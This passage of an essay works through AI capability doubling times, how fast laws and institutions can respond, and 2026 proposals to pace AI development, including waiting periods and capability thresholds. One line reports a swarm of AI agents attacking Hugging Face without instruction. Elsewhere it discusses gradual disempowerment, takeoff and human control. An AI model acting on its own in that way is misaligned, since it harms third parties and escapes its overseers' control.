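People might also fail to notice an acceleration if they speed up with it, as the AI researcher Marcus Hutter pointed out in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). Suppose some minds run on computers and live in a simulated world on the same machines. If the computers become twice as fast, the minds and their world speed up equally, so the minds notice no change. An outsider would see them live through two simulated years in one ordinary year.

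In Solomonoff's example, researchers speed up their own computers, and the growth looks different to them than to outsiders. Outsiders see hyperbolic growth. The first doubling takes two years, each later one takes half as long as the one before, and the formula reaches infinity after four years. By the researchers' own clock, every doubling takes two years, so they see exponential growth that never ends. If the first doubling took two centuries, the formula would reach infinity after 400 years for outsiders, but the researchers would still see steady exponential growth.

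The researchers could discover the speed-up by observing the outside world. After their speed had doubled ten times, one ordinary day would feel to them like 2.8 years, and a month's wait for new chips would feel like 85 years. Most people would be outside and could notice the acceleration because their sense of time would be normal.

### Forecasters' errors

The Forecasting Research Institute has concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert substantially underestimates AI progress. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the panel it surveys every month, made up of leading AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and people with strong forecasting records. Trained forecasters should be among the first to notice the growth, since they can do the arithmetic and follow the data. The panel's members already know what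 exponential growth is, so the three-sentence lesson that helped people judge the pandemic would probably not be enough to correct them.

Converting such an error from test scores into time shows how serious it is. Suppose the odds that an AI system answers a test question correctly double every four months. When the true score is 80%, a forecaster whose curve runs six months late expects 59%. The forecast is 21 points too low, but the six-month delay uses up only about 15% of a 3.3-year lead time. If the odds doubled every 40 years, the same 21-point error would mean a delay of 60 years.

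Not all forecasters err in the same direction. The curve in *AI 2027*, for example, ran ahead of the measured time horizons.

Forecasters also don't expect the economy to show much sign of AI's progress. In early 2026, researchers surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but US economic growth of only 2.5% a year, about half a percentage point above the usual medium-run forecasts. Growth often varies by more than half a point from year to year, so if the respondents are right, the advances will be hard to see in the national accounts.

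## Judging what each doubling time would mean for society

Once people notice growth, what they can do about it depends on how its doubling time compares with the length of a human life or career, or the time it takes to pass a law. The table shows how much growth would occur over three human timespans at six constant doubling times.

| Doubling time | Four-year term of office | 40-year career | 80-year life |
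|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 years | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.06% |
| 1,000 years | 0.3% | 3% | 6% |
| 100 years | 3% | 32% | 74% |
| 20 years | 15% | fourfold | sixteenfold |
| 2 years | fourfold | about a millionfold | about a trillionfold |
| 4 months | about 4,000-fold | no sensible projection | no sensible projection |

At a doubling time of four months, close to the recent pace of AI time horizons, a quantity doubles 30 times in a decade and grows about a billionfold. Over an 80-year life, it would double 240 times and grow by a factor of nearly 2 × 10^72. That is more than the number of atoms in the Milky Way, so nothing that needs materials or energy, such as a population of AI workers, could follow the trend for a lifetime.

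A four-month doubling time may not last even a decade. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the largest training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before power supplies and other limits stop them. They add a 1,000-fold gain from better algorithms, which would raise effective compute ten-millionfold in ten years. That is a doubling about every five months, and it yields a hundredth of the growth that a steady four-month doubling time would give over the decade.

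### From millennia to decades

Hanson estimated that the farming economy doubled about every 900 years. At that rate, output grew by about 6% over an 80-year life, or less than 0.1% a year, which is far less than the difference between a good harvest and a bad one. People saw famines, plagues and wars, and a new crop could transform one region within a generation, but nobody could have noticed the growth of the whole economy. Custom was a sound guide because farming had usually changed little since people's grandparents learned it.

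If machine intelligence doubled every 1,000 years, a government could set up an authority to oversee it and spend a century correcting that authority's mistakes while the machines became only 7% more capable. The hard part would be keeping the authority going, because a thousandfold rise would take 10,000 years and no state has lasted nearly that long.

At a doubling time of a century, machines become 19% more capable in each 25-year generation. Schools, professions and laws can adapt at that pace, and a society has time to replace institutions that fail. But people may overlook a slow loss of influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future even if AI capability never jumps suddenly and no AI system plots to take power. Economies and states serve people partly because companies need workers and governments need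 taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, people lose the leverage that being needed gave them. Competition pushes each company or country to hand over a little more to AI, even if all of them would rather stop.

The argument doesn't require any particular doubling time, but a slow pace makes the loss harder to see. Suppose the share of important decisions that people make halves every century. People judge whether the weather is normal by looking back roughly five years, and in that time the share would fall by only 3%. Over an 80-year life it would fall by 43%, which statisticians could detect, but only if someone had chosen to measure it. After three centuries it would be an eighth of its starting value. Slow change also leaves time to reverse course, if people still have the power to do so when they find out.

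Industrial economies have doubled in a few decades or less, so workers see large changes within their own careers. A person who starts work at 20 and retires at 60 sees output quadruple if it doubles every 20 years. Skills go out of date while people are still using them, so workers have to retrain instead of leaving the adjustment to their children. Legislatures can still keep up, because at that rate the economy grows by only about a quarter in the seven years it might take to prepare a law. With a doubling time of two years, the economy would be 11 times as large by the time the law was ready.

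### Months, and the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act shows how legislation is too slow to keep up with a doubling time of months. The European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law postponed most of them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules.

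The proposal came six years and a little over seven months before December 2027. A doubling time of four months would give almost 20 doublings over that period, or close to a millionfold growth. The 16-month postponement alone would account for four doublings, a factor of 16. With a doubling time of 20 years, growth over the whole period would be 26%, and with one of 1,000 years, less than half a percent.

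AI time horizons took longer than four months to double early in this period. If they doubled every seven or eight months before 2024 and keep doubling every four months until the end of 2027, they will have doubled about 16 times, growing about 65,000-fold. That is still far more than anyone could have planned for in 2021.

A law can remain useful after AI capability doubles. A duty to keep records, or to let a person review a machine's decision, can apply to systems of any ability. Rules that depend on what AI can do, or on how people use it, become outdated more easily. The Commission's draft had no specific rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind today's chatbots, so lawmakers had to add them during negotiations.

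In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. But governments can sometimes move much faster. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own after officials examined its capabilities. The officials could act within weeks because they didn't need a new law.

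Bostrom's three classes of takeoff also centre on the difference between using old powers and creating new ones. Kokotajlo summarises how long each class of takeoff lasts, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes what people could do in that time. The doubling times in the table are based on treating a takeoff as a thousandfold rise at a constant growth rate.

| Takeoff | Length | Example | What Bostrom thinks it allows |
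|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | 50 years, doubling every 5 years | Trying policies in turn, training experts, negotiating treaties, building new safety systems |
| Moderate | Months or years | 3.3 years, doubling every 4 months | Using existing institutions, with little time to test new approaches or solve hard problems of coordination |
| Fast | Minutes to days | 1 day, doubling every 2.4 hours | Almost no deliberation, so the outcome depends on earlier preparations |

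Bostrom thought a slow takeoff less likely than a moderate or fast one. He also expected most early preparations for a slow takeoff to become obsolete, because people would find better solutions along the way. Preparing early therefore matters most if growth is fast. Since nobody knows the doubling time in advance, it makes sense to start with measures that take long to set up and would do little harm if growth were slow, such as training inspectors.

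### Whether society changes as fast as capability

Fast growth in capability does not necessarily bring equally fast social change. In his second post for Princeton CITP, Felten used health to explain why the ten-billionfold gain in computing power had affected society only gradually. Each doubling of computing power helps researchers find drugs and evaluate treatments, but he judged that health improves at a pace more like his savings account, growing at 1% a year.

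The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) develop this view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from the adoption of those products, which can go only as fast as people, organisations and laws change. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They also note that electricity took almost 40 years to show up in productivity statistics. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

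Suppose AI capability doubles every four months, while the share of companies that rely on AI rises from 10% to 90% over 20 years along an S-shaped curve. The share takes 3.7 years to rise from 10% to 20%, and capability doubles 11 times in that period. An employee at a typical company would experience the slow spread of AI and see little of the fast growth in its capability.

But slow adoption limits how many companies use AI without limiting what each can do with it. A hospital that waits 15 years may then install a far more capable system than the first adopters had, and change more abruptly than they did. Some dangers also require very few users. One criminal group with a capable hacking system could do great damage before most offices use AI at all. AI companies can use their own models without waiting for customers, so AI research could speed up long before the rest of the economy.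 Slow adoption is therefore a strong reason to expect gradual change in wages and health, but only a weak one when it comes to cyberattacks or AI that improves AI.

MacAskill and Moorhouse make the opposing case that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. By their estimate, the number of AI researchers that companies could run grows 25-fold a year, because the computing power for running AI grows 2.5-fold and the efficiency of its use grows tenfold. If AI and people each contribute one unit of research effort in some year, the total rises thirteenfold over the next year, from 2 units to about 26.

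With the duplication exponent λ = 0.6 used earlier, thirteen times the effort after one year would make research only 4.7 times as fast. After two years, research would be about 31 times as fast. This makes a tenfold speed-up plausible if the growth continues beyond parity and nothing else holds research back. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that slow or expensive experiments will hold back fields such as particle physics and drug development, while mathematics and computer science move faster. Their estimate also covers only technological progress, not how quickly people would adopt the results.

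One thought experiment illustrates such a pace by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. People walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a quite different and far riskier course.

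The danger comes from people still thinking, talking and learning at their old pace while everything else speeds up. If people sped up too, the same history would just take less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to a normal century of inventions in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Ord's plain tenfold speed-up, which leaves the shape of the growth curve unchanged, would already put people in this position. A law that took as long as the EU's would span 66 years of progress at the old pace. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives several reasons this would be dangerous. AI would probably speed up the development of new capabilities more than safety research or public deliberation. Each new model would also be a larger step beyond the last, so society would have less chance to learn from the harm that moderately capable systems do.

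Another reason is that the gap between competitors would widen. If capability doubles every four months, a company six months behind trails by a factor of 2.8. If everyone then moves ten times as fast and the company is still six months behind, it trails by a factor of about 33,000. If capability had originally doubled only once a century, the same speed-up would leave the company less than 4% behind. So a tenfold speed-up is dangerous only if growth was already fairly fast.

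### Proposals to slow the pace in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter warning that AI progress might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. *Pacing the Frontier* states that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

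The letter's signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development, but they don't say when anyone should use them. This request is more modest than the plea to slow AI development that CNN described in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). Fortune called the letter's wording careful and slightly vague, which may have helped to attract so many signatures.

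In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for a slower pace now. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without any instruction to do so. He proposed three steps:

- independent evaluators who work inside each company with access similar to an employee's
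- common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries
- coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as they are willing and others can check their compliance

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei believed that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make AI systems safer. Trying to gain a year or two would be pointless if the doubling time were 1,000 years. If it were four months, gaining one year over a thousandfold rise would mean stretching it to 5.2 months, and gaining two would mean stretching it to 6.4. Amodei said that progress would still feel fast.

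Extra time is useful only if people have something to do with it. In 2023 many prominent researchers and business leaders called for a six-month pause in AI development, which Amodei thought made little sense then. He compared studying the dangers of advanced AI on the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought the models were capable enough that researchers could study them to learn what goes wrong and how to prevent it.

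Slowing down also has drawbacks. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and delaying medical AI would mean more such deaths. The number depends on how much AI speeds up medicine, which Felten and MacAskill would disagree about.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all endorsed Amodei's call. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk said research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would give hospitals, banks and schools more time to adapt but would not reduce the risk from models that a company uses internally.

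Governments were less receptive. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's development and preserve American dominance. Amodei had given some grounds for that suspicion by combining the proposed slowdown with tighter restrictions on chip sales to China (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

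### What a waiting period would gain

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would include risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Under the speed limit, a company that finished a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones.

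In the mathematics of growth, a waiting period is a fixed delay in the feedback loop, which rules out a finite-time singularity. How much it slows growth depends on how fast growth would otherwise be. Suppose AI does all the research, and each day's progress depends on the models that existed three months earlier:

dA/dt = kA(t − 3 months).

This delay would lengthen a doubling time of one week to more than five weeks, and one of four months to 5.7 months, but would add only two months to a doubling time of 35 years. The rule would therefore restrain growth most when it was most dangerous and hardly matter in a slow takeoff. With a doubling time of 5.7 months instead of four, a thousandfold rise would take 4.8 years instead of 3.3, and the added time is within the range Amodei hoped to gain.

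More detailed modelling gives a much smaller figure. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, assumed that the rule started in January 2027 and covered every improvement. Under those assumptions, the AI Futures Project's model showed a delay of about two months in the full automation of AI research, and of three and a half to five months in the automation of nearly all white-collar work. These are medians of very wide ranges. The equation above overestimates the gain because it assumes that all progress comes from AI's newest models, whereas companies also advance by buying chips and using older models. Two months is half a doubling at the current pace, and a small fraction of the time needed to pass the law.

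Anthropic also adopted its own 14-day waiting period as an experiment and postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that the 14-day rule, if Anthropic kept it throughout a takeoff, would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. He estimates that the six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the postponement, which makes up for part of the lost time.

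Outsiders cannot easily check even these modest steps. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. It accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company had told investors in October that there would be a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could settle these doubts if they were free to publish their findings.

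OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei. It calls for limits on how far AI may surpass people, and these limits could rise as safeguards improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI suggests asking whether people can reliably monitor what a model does. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay that Pachocki published on 22 November.

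A threshold limits how capable models can be, so the delay it causes depends on how long the safeguards take to develop. If researchers need two years to learn how to monitor a new kind of model, and capability doubles every four months, developers would have to forgo six doublings. If capability doubled every century, it would rise by only 1.4% in those two years, and the safeguards would probably be ready before anyone reached the threshold. The proposal also needs a reliable measure, and the text-prediction score that OpenAI favours is based on little test data.

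Critics who want a much longer delay object to both plans. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports Amodei's wish to let US states go further than a federal law, but doubts Anthropic's strategy of staying among the leaders to set a good example, since it also encourages rivals to race. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban superintelligence, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

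Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. This objection is stronger when the doubling time is shorter. If capability doubles every four months, a country that pauses for five years misses 15 doublings, and a rival that carries on could end up about 33,000 times as capable. Each side would then have a strong reason to cheat, and any agreement would need strict inspection. If capability doubled every century, the same pause would put the country less than 4% behind, and an agreement would be much easier to keep.
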